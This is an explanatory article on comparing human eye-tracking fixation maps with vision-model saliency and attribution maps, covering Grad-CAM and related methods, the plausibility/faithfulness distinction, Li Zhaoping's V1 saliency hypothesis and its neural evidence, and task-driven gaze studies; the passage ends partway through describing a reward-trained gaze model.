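# Human gaze and model saliency: what their agreement shows about a vision model's reasons

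## What is compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

Studies of human gaze and model saliency compare two heatmaps of the same picture. One shows where people's eyes rested. The other shows which parts of the picture matter to the output of a computer vision model, usually a neural network that sorts pictures into classes. Agreement is the measured similarity of the two heatmaps.

The comparison is mostly of practical interest. A large image classifier has tens of millions of parameters and produces no readable explanation of its answers. Even a highly accurate model can reach right answers from cues that just happen to accompany them. People who rely on the model would like to know whether it uses the evidence a competent person would use, and gaze seems to be an easy way to record that evidence.

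Suppose a classifier reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and its heatmap highlights the heart. A radiologist reading the same image also looks mainly at the heart. This agreement does not by itself show that the classifier judged the heart's size, as the radiologist did.

### From eye movements to a fixation map

People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of gaze, so they inspect a picture in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations, that typically last a few tenths of a second. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded the gaze of five radiologists as they dictated reports on 2,616 chest X-rays. A camera below the screen filmed one eye a thousand times a second. To calibrate the tracker, each radiologist first looked at 13 targets in known positions.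 The tracker recorded where the pupil and the cornea appeared in the camera image for each target, and interpolated for the rest of the screen. In the main phase, the remaining error averaged 0.44 degrees of visual angle, or about half a centimetre at that viewing distance.

Software then divides the gaze positions into fixations and saccades, mainly by speed. In this set-up, eye movement faster than 35 degrees per second counted as a saccade. Removing the saccades and blinks leaves a list of fixations, each with a position and a duration.

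To turn the list into a fixation map, researchers place a smooth round bump (a Gaussian) on every fixation, make it taller the longer the fixation lasted, and add up the bumps. The value of the map at a point *p* is

$$F(p)=\sum_i d_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>i</sub>* are the position and duration of fixation *i*, and σ, the width of the blur, is often one degree of visual angle. The blur stands for the uncertainty about where exactly the person was looking.

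Turning fixations into a heatmap involves choices. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, tracked the gaze of 25 people as they sorted photographs of scenes into categories. They dropped the first fixation of each trial and all fixations under 180 milliseconds, then pooled everyone's fixations without weighting individuals equally, so a person who looked longer counted for more. Any such heatmap also discards the order of events, so it could not show that the radiologists recorded by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it.

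### Four things called "saliency" or "attention"

In research on human vision, bottom-up saliency is how strongly a location in an image attracts the eye because of the image itself, regardless of the viewer's goal. A red bar among green ones is salient in this sense. On a chest X-ray, a pacemaker, with its hard, bright edges, is probably more salient than the soft outline of the heart. According to Li Zhaoping's V1 saliency hypothesis, this attraction originates in the primary visual cortex (V1). A fixation map reflects both bottom-up saliency and what the viewer was trying to find out.

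Programs that predict gaze are also called saliency models. They learn from recorded fixations and predict the fixation map for a new picture. They don't explain a classifier's decisions, though the distinction blurs when one network both predicts gaze and classifies images. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, trained a network with two outputs on X-rays that a single radiologist had read. One output classified the X-ray as normal, pneumonia or heart failure, and the other reproduced the radiologist's gaze heatmap. The reproduced heatmaps looked much like the radiologist's, and Karargyris and colleagues present them as an aid to explaining the model. But they had trained that output to match the radiologist's heatmaps, and the network does not compute its diagnosis from the heatmap.

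An attribution map is an attempt to explain a particular output. Researchers compute it separately from the model's normal run, for example from gradients or by covering parts of the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, called theirs a "class saliency map". The name is still used, although the map does not measure what draws a viewer's eye.

Attention weights, by contrast, are numbers that some networks compute while processing an image, and they set how much each image patch contributes to the next computation. Transformers, the type of network behind most current vision-language models, use them throughout. Other networks can have them too. For example, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, added "attention gates" to an X-ray classifier.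 These modules compute a mask and multiply the network's internal feature maps by it.

"Model map" here means any heatmap, from attribution or from attention weights, that is meant to show which parts of an image matter to a model. It helps to avoid saying that a model "looks" at part of an image because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a standard convolutional network (one that passes small filters over the whole image) processes every region. A dark corner in its attribution map means that the corner added little to the decision, while in a fixation map it means that nobody inspected the corner closely. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does describe a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but it puts the phrase in quotation marks.

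### Ways of making a model map

The input gradient measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues reason from a linear scorer, in which each pixel's weight is its importance, and approximate the network around the given image *I*<sub>0</sub> by such a scorer:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

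The map shows the size of *w* at each pixel, using the largest value if there are several colour channels. For the X-ray classifier, a bright patch over the heart means that slightly lightening or darkening that area would change the "enlarged heart" score a lot. This is not quite the same as how much the heart contributed to the score.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse feature maps *A<sup>k</sup>*, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

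$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_c=\max\left(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Here *Z* is the number of cells in a feature map. The result is often a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture. On the 1,024-pixel photographs that Müller and colleagues used, one cell covers a square about 73 pixels wide. This coarseness accounts for some of the resemblance between Grad-CAM maps and fixation maps, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues list it among their reasons for expecting the two to be similar.

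An occlusion map comes from a cruder procedure. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering one part of the image after another with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output. The region that mattered most is the one that lowers the score most when covered. The method is slow because the model must be run again for every position of the square, but it does measure how the output responds to a change in the image.

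Attention rollout, a method for transformers, estimates how much each image patch feeds into the final summary. It averages each layer's attention weights, adds a term for the information that bypasses the attention step, and multiplies the resulting tables from the first layer to the last. The basic version does not depend on the class, so an X-ray model that scores many diagnoses in one run gets the same rollout map for all of them.

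The choice of saliency method matters. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 (1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation), higher than for the older methods they tried. Changing the method does not by itself remove a further mismatch with gaze. Grad-CAM gives one map per diagnosis, while a radiologist's fixation map covers the search for everything that might be wrong. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore had to blend the maps for 14 labels before comparing them with gaze, and they got the best scores by weighting all the labels equally. They suggest that this is because radiologists must also check for abnormalities that turn out to be absent.

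### Plausibility and faithfulness

A saliency map that highlights the heart can convince a radiologist and still misdescribe the classifier's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They wrote about language processing, but the definitions also apply to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

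For heatmaps, researchers tend to use a narrower definition of plausibility that they can compute. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) defines it as agreement between an explanation and human annotations. By this definition, a model's map is plausible to the degree that it matches what people consider the relevant evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model's reasoning. The system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers. Yet users learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's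 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided correct answers. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation, and human labels introduce ideas about what the model ought to do. A fixation map is a human-provided standard of this kind, so agreement with gaze measures plausibility, however carefully one computes it. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model, for instance by greying out the heart in the image and checking whether the classifier still predicts that it is enlarged.

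Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which nobody could read. Any heatmap leaves things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for ways to say when a method is faithful enough for a given use.

### The certifying argument

People draw conclusions about models from heatmaps, sometimes with good results. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the model had learned the stereotype. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. In another experiment, they showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks that had given the same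 correct answers. On average, the workers rated the network that was more accurate overall as more reliable.

With the doctors and nurses, a map in the wrong place gave away a bad reason. The certifying argument runs the other way and takes a map in the right place as a sign of a good reason. Authors seldom write it out in full. For the X-ray classifier it goes like this:

1. People look at the evidence they use. The radiologist's fixations on the heart show that the radiologist judged the heart from what was there. Karargyris and colleagues found that in heart failure their radiologist's gaze tended to fall on the enlarged heart, on the nearby roots of the lungs and on the lungs generally, and they conclude that gaze shows how an expert attends to the relevant parts. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) makes a similar inference from five radiologists and 41 X-rays: for a collapsed lung,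 gaze gathered at the top and edges of the lungs, where the condition typically shows.

2. The model map shows what the model used. The glow over the heart means that the classifier's answer came from the heart region. Selvaraju and colleagues put it this way when they describe the Grad-CAM heatmap as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". This step assumes faithfulness.

3. A high agreement score means that the two maps pick out the same places. The usual yardstick for "high" is the human ceiling, the agreement between one person, or group of people, and another. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that on one measure Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists about as well as the radiologists matched each other. On a different measure they fell clearly short, so this step depends on what the score rewards.

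4. The same place means the same reason. If the radiologist and the classifier both relied on the heart region, both relied on the size of the heart.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the classifier calls the heart enlarged for the radiologist's reason.

All four steps have to hold, and they need different kinds of evidence. Eye-movement research bears on step 1, experiments on models bear on step 2, and step 3 is largely a question of statistics. Step 4 is easy to overlook because it sounds like common sense. But the heart region of an X-ray can also contain pacemaker leads, and a classifier could have learned that patients with leads often have enlarged hearts. Its saliency map would then highlight the heart region even though the classifier was relying on the leads.

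The argument also works with regions drawn by hand. If a radiologist outlines the heart instead of having their gaze tracked, step 1 becomes a claim about what people mark as evidence. The other steps stay the same, so experiments with hand-drawn regions can test them too. The advantage of gaze is that radiologists produce it during their ordinary work, without extra effort, and some developers already use it. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "a crucial cue for visual reasoning" and use it in training to push the model towards matching dictated sentences with the image patches that radiologists fixated.

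## How does the V1 saliency hypothesis explain where people look?

A red berry among green leaves draws the eye before the viewer has recognised it as a berry. So the brain must be able to rank the places in view without first working out what is in them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s Li Zhaoping, a computational neuroscientist, proposed that V1 does this ranking. (Li's papers since late 2002 give Zhaoping as the surname.)

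Each V1 cell responds to a small patch of the visual field. Most cells are also tuned, firing most for a particular orientation, colour or direction of motion. Neuroscientists had generally seen these responses as a first description of the picture, for later areas to interpret. According to the V1 saliency hypothesis, the same firing rates also rank places in the picture by saliency. A place's saliency is the highest firing rate among the cells that respond to it, whatever feature the most active cell is tuned to.

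### Suppression between similar cells

Horizontal connections run sideways within V1 and mostly link cells with similar tuning. An active cell excites small local cells, which inhibit its neighbours, so nearby cells tuned to the same feature reduce each other's firing. This is called iso-feature suppression. In a field of horizontal bars, each bar activates a cell tuned to horizontal, and these cells suppress one another. A lone vertical bar among them activates a cell tuned to vertical, which has no active neighbours with the same tuning. That cell escapes the suppression and fires more than the rest, and the eye goes to the vertical bar.

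Recordings from animals had already shown the hypothesis's main effect, which is that surrounding bars reduce a cell's response to a bar. The response falls most when the surrounding bars are parallel, less when they point in random directions, and least when they are perpendicular. But the response rises when the bar lines up with its neighbours to form a smooth contour. Li Zhaoping built both effects into a computer model of V1 and tested whether its firing rates could predict how easily people find things.

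The standard account at the time came from Koch and Ullman in 1985, and Itti, Koch and colleagues later turned it into a widely used computer program. The program starts with separate maps for features such as colour and orientation, each marking the places where its feature differs from the surroundings. It adds these into a master map, which no longer records which feature made a place stand out. Many researchers assumed that the master map must be in a higher brain area such as the parietal cortex, because V1 cells are tuned to particular features, while the master map represents saliency regardless of feature.

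Li Zhaoping answered that cells tuned to different features can still share a scale, their firing rate. If a cell tuned to red and a cell tuned to leftward motion fire at the same rate, the two places are equally salient, and no further map is needed to compare them. The V1 hypothesis therefore differs from the older model on where saliency arises. It also takes the maximum response across features, whereas the older model sums them.

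### A cross among bars

To compare the model with human search, Li Zhaoping measured how far the response to one item, *S*, stands out from the responses to all the items in the picture:

$$z=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the mean response and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation. An item with a *z* of 3 or more should pop out. A target with a negative *z* is less salient than the average distractor, and people should have to search for it item by item. Only the order of the responses matters for deciding where to look first, so the brain does not need to calculate *z*.

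One simulated picture contains a single cross among vertical bars, all of equal contrast. The mean response is 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.034. The cross's horizontal bar is the only one of its kind, and the response to it is 0.4, so

$$z=\frac{0.4-0.17}{0.034}\approx 6.8$$

The published value is 7 because the printed figures are rounded. The cross is as salient as its most salient part, so no cell needs to be tuned to crosses.

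With the roles swapped, a vertical bar among crosses gets a *z* of only 0.8. Every cross contains a vertical bar, so the cell responding to the target has as many active neighbours tuned to its orientation as the cells responding to the vertical bars in the crosses. People show the same asymmetry, finding a cross among bars much more easily than a bar among crosses. Any theory in which difficulty depends only on how much two items differ has trouble explaining this, because a cross and a bar differ by the same amount whichever is the target. The model also reproduced five subtler asymmetries known from experiments, in which neither item has an orientation that the other lacks.

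| Easier search | *z* | Harder search | *z* |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Cross among vertical bars | 7.0 | Vertical bar among crosses | 0.8 |
| Circle with a gap among closed circles | 9.7 | Closed circle among circles with gaps | 0.41 |
| Converging pair of lines among parallel pairs | 1.8 | Parallel pair among converging pairs | −1.4 |
| Long line among short lines | 1.07 | Short line among long lines | −0.06 |
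| Curved line among straight lines | 1.12 | Straight line among curved lines | 0.3 |
| Ellipse among circles | 2.8 | Circle among ellipses | 0.7 |

All six came from one set of connection strengths. Some of the explanations are less obvious than the one for the cross. Ellipses make a noisier background than circles because the interaction between two ellipses also depends on how they lie relative to each other. This noise raises the standard deviation and so lowers the *z* of a circle among them. The order of the numbers is more reliable than their sizes. For example, an artificially regular background inflates the 9.7 for the circle with a gap.

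In the model, an irregular background makes a bar much less salient, which fits the everyday experience that things are harder to spot in a mess. A bar tilted 45 degrees among neat rows of bars tilted 15 degrees has a *z* of 3.4. Scattering the same bars irregularly cuts it to 0.22, and varying their tilt cuts it to 0.25.

The model also explains why some combinations of features are hard to find. A red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars doesn't pop out, even though it is the only one of its kind. Its red neighbours suppress the cell tuned to red, and its vertical neighbours suppress the cell tuned to vertical. A cell tuned to both red and vertical could escape this suppression, so the difficulty of the search should depend on how many such cells V1 has. In one simulation of such a search, the target's *z* was −0.1 without doubly tuned cells and 5.3 with them, though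 Li Zhaoping chose the settings to show an extreme case.

### Predictions that the older model does not make

Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so several tests of the V1 hypothesis have focused on cases where it predicts something unexpected.

Zhaoping and May (2007), in *Psychophysical Tests of the Hypothesis of a Bottom-Up Saliency Map*, tested the maximum rule. When a texture of left-tilted bars sits next to one of right-tilted bars, the border is easy to see because the bars there have fewer parallel neighbours. The test adds a checkerboard pattern of horizontal and vertical bars over the whole picture. Under a sum rule, the new bars add about the same amount everywhere, so the border should still stand out. Under the maximum rule, the new bars determine the saliency at most places, because each has perpendicular neighbours and is therefore suppressed less. Saliency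 is then high everywhere, and the border should be harder to find. People found it much harder to locate, as the maximum rule predicts.

People usually find a target faster when it is perpendicular to the uniformly oriented items around it. A later study, *Parallel Advantage* (Zhaoping, 2022), tested a case in which the V1 hypothesis predicts the opposite. Each item was a pair of disks, and the line joining them set its orientation. The target's disks were both white or both black, while every other item had one of each. A black-and-white pair activates V1 cells less when it lies along their preferred orientation than when it lies across it. A target parallel to the other items therefore activates cells that those items leave fairly quiet, so it escapes their suppression and should be easier to find than a perpendicular one. People found the parallel target more easily, as predicted.

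The best-known prediction is that a bar can be salient because of a difference people cannot see. With a stereoscope or 3D glasses, an experimenter can show each eye a different picture. The viewer sees the two combined and usually cannot tell which eye a given bar was shown to. But many V1 cells respond more to one eye than to the other, and cells tuned to the same eye suppress each other. So a bar shown to the left eye among bars shown to the right eye, called an ocular singleton, should be salient even though it looks like the rest.

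Li Zhaoping reported the test in 2008 and followed it up in 2012, and Zhaoping (2020) summarises the results. Observers searched for a bar with a unique orientation. An ocular singleton elsewhere in the display, irrelevant to the task, drew gaze away from the target, often with the first eye movement, and slowed the search. Observers did not find the singleton distinctive, and it drew their gaze even when they could not guess whether one was present. In related displays, a bar with a unique orientation became more salient when it was also the only bar shown to its eye.

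This is strong evidence against a saliency map computed from scratch in the higher cortex. V1 is the only cortical area with many cells tuned to the eye of origin, so later areas have little information from which to compute the difference. The result doesn't settle where the final map is, though, because a structure outside the cortex could receive the signal from V1.

### A prediction without free parameters

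These predictions specify which of two searches should be faster, but not by how much. Zhaoping and Zhe (2015), in *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map*, derived a numerical prediction for displays of 660 bars that are identical except for one. The odd bar differs in colour (C), motion direction (M), orientation (O), any two of these, or all three. Given the reaction times for the six kinds of search in which the bar differs in one or two features, the hypothesis predicts the whole distribution of reaction times when it differs in all three, with no adjustable parameters.

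The derivation starts from the assumption that the reaction time depends only on the highest V1 response to the odd bar, and falls as that response rises. Call this relation *f*. Its exact shape is unknown and differs between people, but because *f* only ever falls, the highest response always goes with the shortest time:

$$f(\max(a,b))=\min(f(a),f(b))$$

Suppose V1 had only cells tuned to colour alone and cells tuned to orientation alone. A bar unique in both would free both kinds of cell from suppression, and the stronger response would set the saliency. The reaction time would then behave like the winner of a race between two single-feature searches:

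$$RT_{CO}=\min(RT_C,RT_O)$$

Responses vary from trial to trial, so the equals sign here means that the two sides have the same distribution. But V1 also has cells tuned to colour and orientation together. Such a cell escapes two kinds of suppression when it responds to a bar unique in both features, but only one when the bar is unique in colour alone. Real searches should therefore be faster than the race model predicts, though too little is known about V1 to predict by how much.

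Zhaoping and Zhe got round this by finding an equation in which the unknown contributions cancel:

$$\min(RT_{CMO},RT_C,RT_M,RT_O)=\min(RT_{CM},RT_{CO},RT_{MO})$$

Cells tuned to both colour and orientation contribute the same three responses to each side. On the left, the CMO search contributes their response to a bar unique in both features, the C search their response to one unique in colour only, and the O search their response to one unique in orientation only. On the right, the CO, CM and MO searches contribute the same responses, in that order. The other doubly tuned cells also contribute equally to both sides, and the response of each type of cell tuned to a single feature appears twice on each side.

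Cells tuned to all three features would make the two sides of the equation unequal. A bar unique in all three features escapes all three kinds of suppression, and these cells' response to it would appear only on the left side. V1 appears to have no such cells, but later areas seem to. So the equation should hold if V1 sets the saliency and fail if those later areas contribute.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which six observers did all seven kinds of search. For all six, the predicted and observed distributions were statistically indistinguishable. Zhaoping and Zhe repeated the analysis in 320 variants. Across these, an average of 0.5 of the six observers violated the equation, no more than chance would produce.

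A failure to find a difference could mean that the data were too weak to show it. To check this, Zhaoping and Zhe tested equations that should be false. Data from about 3.5 of eight observers violated the simple race for colour and orientation, and two similarly complicated but wrong equations also failed. The check was less convincing for displays with green background bars, where fewer of the wrong equations failed. The derivation also assumes that the responses of different types of cell fluctuate independently.

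The review *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* objects that reaction times cannot show that the saliency map is in V1, and that the hypothesis lacked supporting neural data. Even a perfect fit to reaction times would not locate the map, because another structure with the same kinds of tuning and suppression would produce the same times. Locating it requires recordings from the brain.

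### Recordings from people

Brain recordings of saliency can be confounded because, once people notice an odd bar, higher areas may send signals back to V1, and the recording then picks up attention as well as its cause. Zhang, Zhaoping and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Activities in V1 Create a Bottom-Up Saliency Map*, tried to avoid this by making the odd bars invisible. They flashed a texture containing a small patch of differently tilted bars, then masked it so quickly that people could not guess above chance whether the patch was on the left or right. The bars in the patch were tilted 7.5, 15, 30 or 90 degrees from those in the background. At every difference except 7.5 degrees, the patch still drew attention, which improved performance on a visual task there.

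This benefit tended to be larger in people with a stronger V1 response in functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and oxygen. It also tended to be larger in people with a stronger response in the earliest part of the electrical signal at the scalp, about 50 milliseconds after the texture appeared. The intraparietal sulcus, a parietal area often linked to attention, showed no significant response. Zhaoping suggests that the "saliency signals" usually seen there may reflect awareness of the salient item.

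Betz and colleagues objected in 2013 that V1 activity follows contrast or luminance instead of saliency, and that experiments with simple bar textures cannot show whether V1 holds the finished saliency map or an intermediate step toward it. In *Neural activities in V1 create the bottom-up saliency map of natural scenes* (2016), Chen, Zhang and colleagues responded by showing people dim photographs, each with one salient region to the lower left or right, for 50 milliseconds before masking them. Regions with higher computed saliency drew more attention and evoked a larger V1 response. V1 was the only area where the response correlated with the attentional effect across people.

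The experiment extends the finding from bars to photographs, but it has limits as a test of the theory. Only eleven people contributed usable fMRI data. Average brightness did not differ reliably between the more and less salient images, but contrast is harder to separate from saliency in a photograph. Chen and colleagues also chose the salient regions with the Itti and Koch program, so their result is better evidence of where the brain represents saliency than of whether it sums the responses to different features or takes their maximum.

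### The superior colliculus and the parietal cortex

The main alternative to V1 as the site of the saliency map is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs gaze shifts. In *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing*, White, Berg and colleagues (2017) recorded from it while monkeys watched videos of natural scenes. A computational saliency model predicted the activity of cells in the colliculus's upper layers well. These layers receive no direct input from the frontal and parietal cortex, so the saliency signal probably did not come from those areas.

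A second set of recordings challenged the V1 hypothesis. In *Superior colliculus encodes visual saliency before the primary visual cortex*, White, Kan and colleagues (2017) compared V1 with the superior colliculus. V1 cells responded first when a picture appeared, but colliculus cells were the first to respond differently to salient and non-salient items. On this view, V1 supplies the features, and the colliculus turns them into a saliency map that doesn't depend on which feature makes an item stand out.

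Yan, Zhaoping and Li (2018), in *Bottom-up saliency and top-down learning in the primary visual cortex of monkeys*, looked for the early V1 signal that was missing from those recordings. Earlier studies had found such a signal but had not linked it to eye movements, and some researchers argued that V1 marks any unusual item, whether or not it is salient. Two monkeys with electrodes in V1 had 800 milliseconds to look at a bar whose orientation differed from its neighbours' by 15 to 90 degrees.

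Turning a bar changes a cell's response even when the bar is alone, so Yan and colleagues had to separate saliency from ordinary tuning. They pooled recording sites whose preferred orientations lay about 45 degrees to either side of the background's, so that the effects of tuning cancelled. The remaining response grew with the difference in orientation between the bar and its neighbours. This effect was present from the start of the response, even before the monkeys had learned the task. A second component, about 40 milliseconds later, appeared only with practice.

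When the same display appeared repeatedly, eye movements tended to be faster and more accurate on trials with higher early V1 responses. In the first days of training, this link was present 40 to 60 milliseconds after the display appeared when orientation differences were large. Zhaoping argues that this is too early for the signal to have come from the colliculus or higher cortex, and that the slower V1 signal in the rival recordings reflects feedback. Yan and colleagues add that monkeys lose all visually guided saccades after damage to V1 and take more than two months to recover them. Damage to V2 or V4, the next areas along, largely spares the ability to detect an odd bar. The lesion results show that the colliculus normally depends on V1, but they don't explain why two laboratories found such different timing.

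Some of the evidence for the parietal cortex also comes from experiments on monkeys. When researchers inactivated part of it, the animals' behaviour depended less on how salient things were. But that would also happen if the parietal cortex received a saliency signal from elsewhere and combined it with the animal's goals.

In *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured separate layers of the cortex to distinguish the three possible origins of the saliency signal. Signals from a lower area arrive mainly in the middle layers, while feedback arrives mainly in the deep and superficial layers. V1's horizontal connections are densest in its superficial layers. If V1 creates the saliency signal, the signal should be strongest in V1's superficial layers and in the middle layers of the parietal cortex. If the parietal cortex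 creates it, the signal should be strong in the deep parietal layers. If the colliculus creates it, the signal should be stronger in V1's middle layers than in its superficial ones.

Twenty people in a 7-tesla scanner, with a resolution of 0.82 millimetres, counted faint dimmings of a central cross while an irrelevant texture of bars flashed below it. A patch of four bars was tilted 90, 15 or 0 degrees from the others. The extra response to the 90-degree patch, compared with the 15-degree patch, was strongest in the superficial layers of V1 and the middle layers of the intraparietal sulcus, as the V1 hypothesis predicts. In a separate test, people with a larger V1 difference also differed more in their sensitivity to the two patches, with a correlation of 0.54. The corresponding correlations in V2 and the parietal cortex were slightly negative and not significant.

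The parietal signal differs from the 2012 result, which Liu and colleagues attribute to sharper imaging and to people now being able to see the patches. More awkwardly, the 15-degree patch evoked a slightly weaker response than no odd patch at all, whereas the hypothesis would suggest a slightly stronger one. They attribute this to blurring with the suppressed response to neighbouring bars. The scan did not cover the colliculus, so the evidence against it is indirect.

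Recent work has not settled the argument. *Much higher covariation with foveation timing by superior colliculus* found that activity in the colliculus tracked the timing of monkeys' saccades far more closely than V1 activity did. Its targets were single disks on a grey background, with no similar neighbours to produce suppression, so the study tests how visual signals lead to eye movements but does not test where saliency originates. One would also expect the closer link in the colliculus if it carries out a choice based on V1's signals.

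In *Noise correlations and neuronal diversity may limit the utility of winner-take-all readout*, simulated pop-out search performed poorly when the target was taken to be at the location of the single most active cell. People find such targets easily, and the paper also cites behavioural and monkey evidence for V1's role, so it presents the mismatch as a puzzle. Its conclusion holds only under the model's assumptions about how cells vary and how the brain picks the winner. Still, the V1 hypothesis also needs to explain how other parts of the brain reliably identify the most active location when the cells are noisy.

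### What the theory leaves out

*The V1 hypothesis* (Zhaoping, 2014) presents the theory as an account of how the image itself guides attention, before attention has selected anything for closer study. Being drawn to an item is different from being aware of it, as the ocular singleton shows, and from recognising it. The original model simplifies by leaving out feedback from higher areas. Real V1 cells receive this feedback within a fraction of a second, and practice changed the later part of the V1 response in the monkeys studied by Yan and colleagues.

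The experiments use brief flashes, masks or a distracting task to keep the viewer's goals from affecting the measurement. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray, by contrast, has a definite question and many seconds to look. The hypothesis could explain why the hard edges of a pacemaker might attract an early glance, but it doesn't predict how long the radiologist then studies the heart, because that depends on the task.

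## Does looking at something mean using it as evidence?

The certifying argument begins with the claim that people look at the evidence they use. The relevant studies either give viewers a goal or try to infer their goal.

### The question changes the gaze

The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed one person the same painting seven times, for three minutes each, with a different task each time. The painting, Ilya Repin's *They Did Not Expect Him*, shows a man returning from exile to his startled family. The person's pattern of fixations changed with the task. Yarbus concluded that people fixate on things that "carry or may carry essential or useful information".

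Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. When asked to estimate how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half their viewing time on him. When asked to guess what the family had been doing before he came in, they spent the largest share, about 30%, on the children. When asked only to look carefully, they spent a third of the time on the background. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting may explain some of the differences.

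Fačevicová and colleagues also tried to infer the task from the gaze. Earlier attempts had produced conflicting results on whether this was possible. Using only the share of time spent on each of seven regions, a simple statistical classifier identified the right task 51.7% of the time, against about 14% for guessing. It often misclassified people who were memorising the clothes as estimating ages, since both tasks send the eyes to the human figures. A fixation on the mother doesn't reveal whether the viewer was studying her face or her dress. Similarly, a radiologist might look at the heart to judge its size or to check a pacemaker lead.

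The task seems to matter even more outside the laboratory. *Task-Dependent Eye-Movement Patterns in Viewing Art* cites studies in which people driving, making tea or making sandwiches looked at what the task required and ignored salient but irrelevant things.

### Fixations as a way of gathering information

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, propose that people looking at a scene without a task are, by default, trying to understand what is going on. Four groups of 50 people viewed the same photographs. One group viewed them freely, and the other three had to describe the scene, count objects or search for an object. When fixations on people in the pictures were excluded, the free viewers' fixation maps correlated 0.54 with the describers' maps, 0.42 with the counters' and 0.32 with the searchers'.

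The two photographs in each pair were nearly identical, but a small change altered the story. A projector, for example, was crucial in one picture and irrelevant in the other. Murlidaran and Eckstein identified the crucial object by removing objects one at a time and measuring how much people's descriptions changed. People viewing the pictures freely fixated an object more often in the picture where it was crucial.

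Murlidaran and Eckstein tested whether looking at the crucial object helps people understand a scene, or whether people look at it only after they have understood the scene. They told two further groups of 15 people where to look. One group held their gaze on the crucial object for half a second, and the other on an irrelevant object. Those who looked at the crucial object described the scene more accurately. This is good evidence for the first step of the certifying argument, because the experimenters chose where people looked, so understanding the scene could not have directed their gaze. However, the scenes showed a person or a hand and an implied action. Murlidaran and Eckstein expect fixations to matter less for a picture of an ordinary kitchen or forest, which people may understand without moving their eyes.

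A model can test whether seeking information is enough to produce human-like gaze. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, took a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text and produces text, and gave it an imitation of human eyesight. The picture is sharp at the point of fixation and blurred elsewhere. At a distance of *θ* degrees from that point, the relative resolution is

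$$R(\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\theta}$$

They set *α* to 0.63, the value at which the model, following people's recorded fixations, described scenes about as accurately as those people did. At this setting, the resolution five degrees from fixation is about a ninth of its value at the centre. Each new fixation sharpens another part of the picture, and the earlier parts stay sharp.

A small added network chooses where to look next from a grid of 400 positions. Murlidaran and colleagues trained it by reward on 24,000 images, without showing it any human gaze. Let $C_j$ be the similarity between the model's description after *j* fixations and its description of the fully sharp picture. Before rescaling, the reward for fixation *j* is

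$$r_j=\max\left(0,\;C_j-\max_{k<j}C_k\right)$$

A fixation therefore earns something only if it brings the description closer to the full one than any earlier fixation did.

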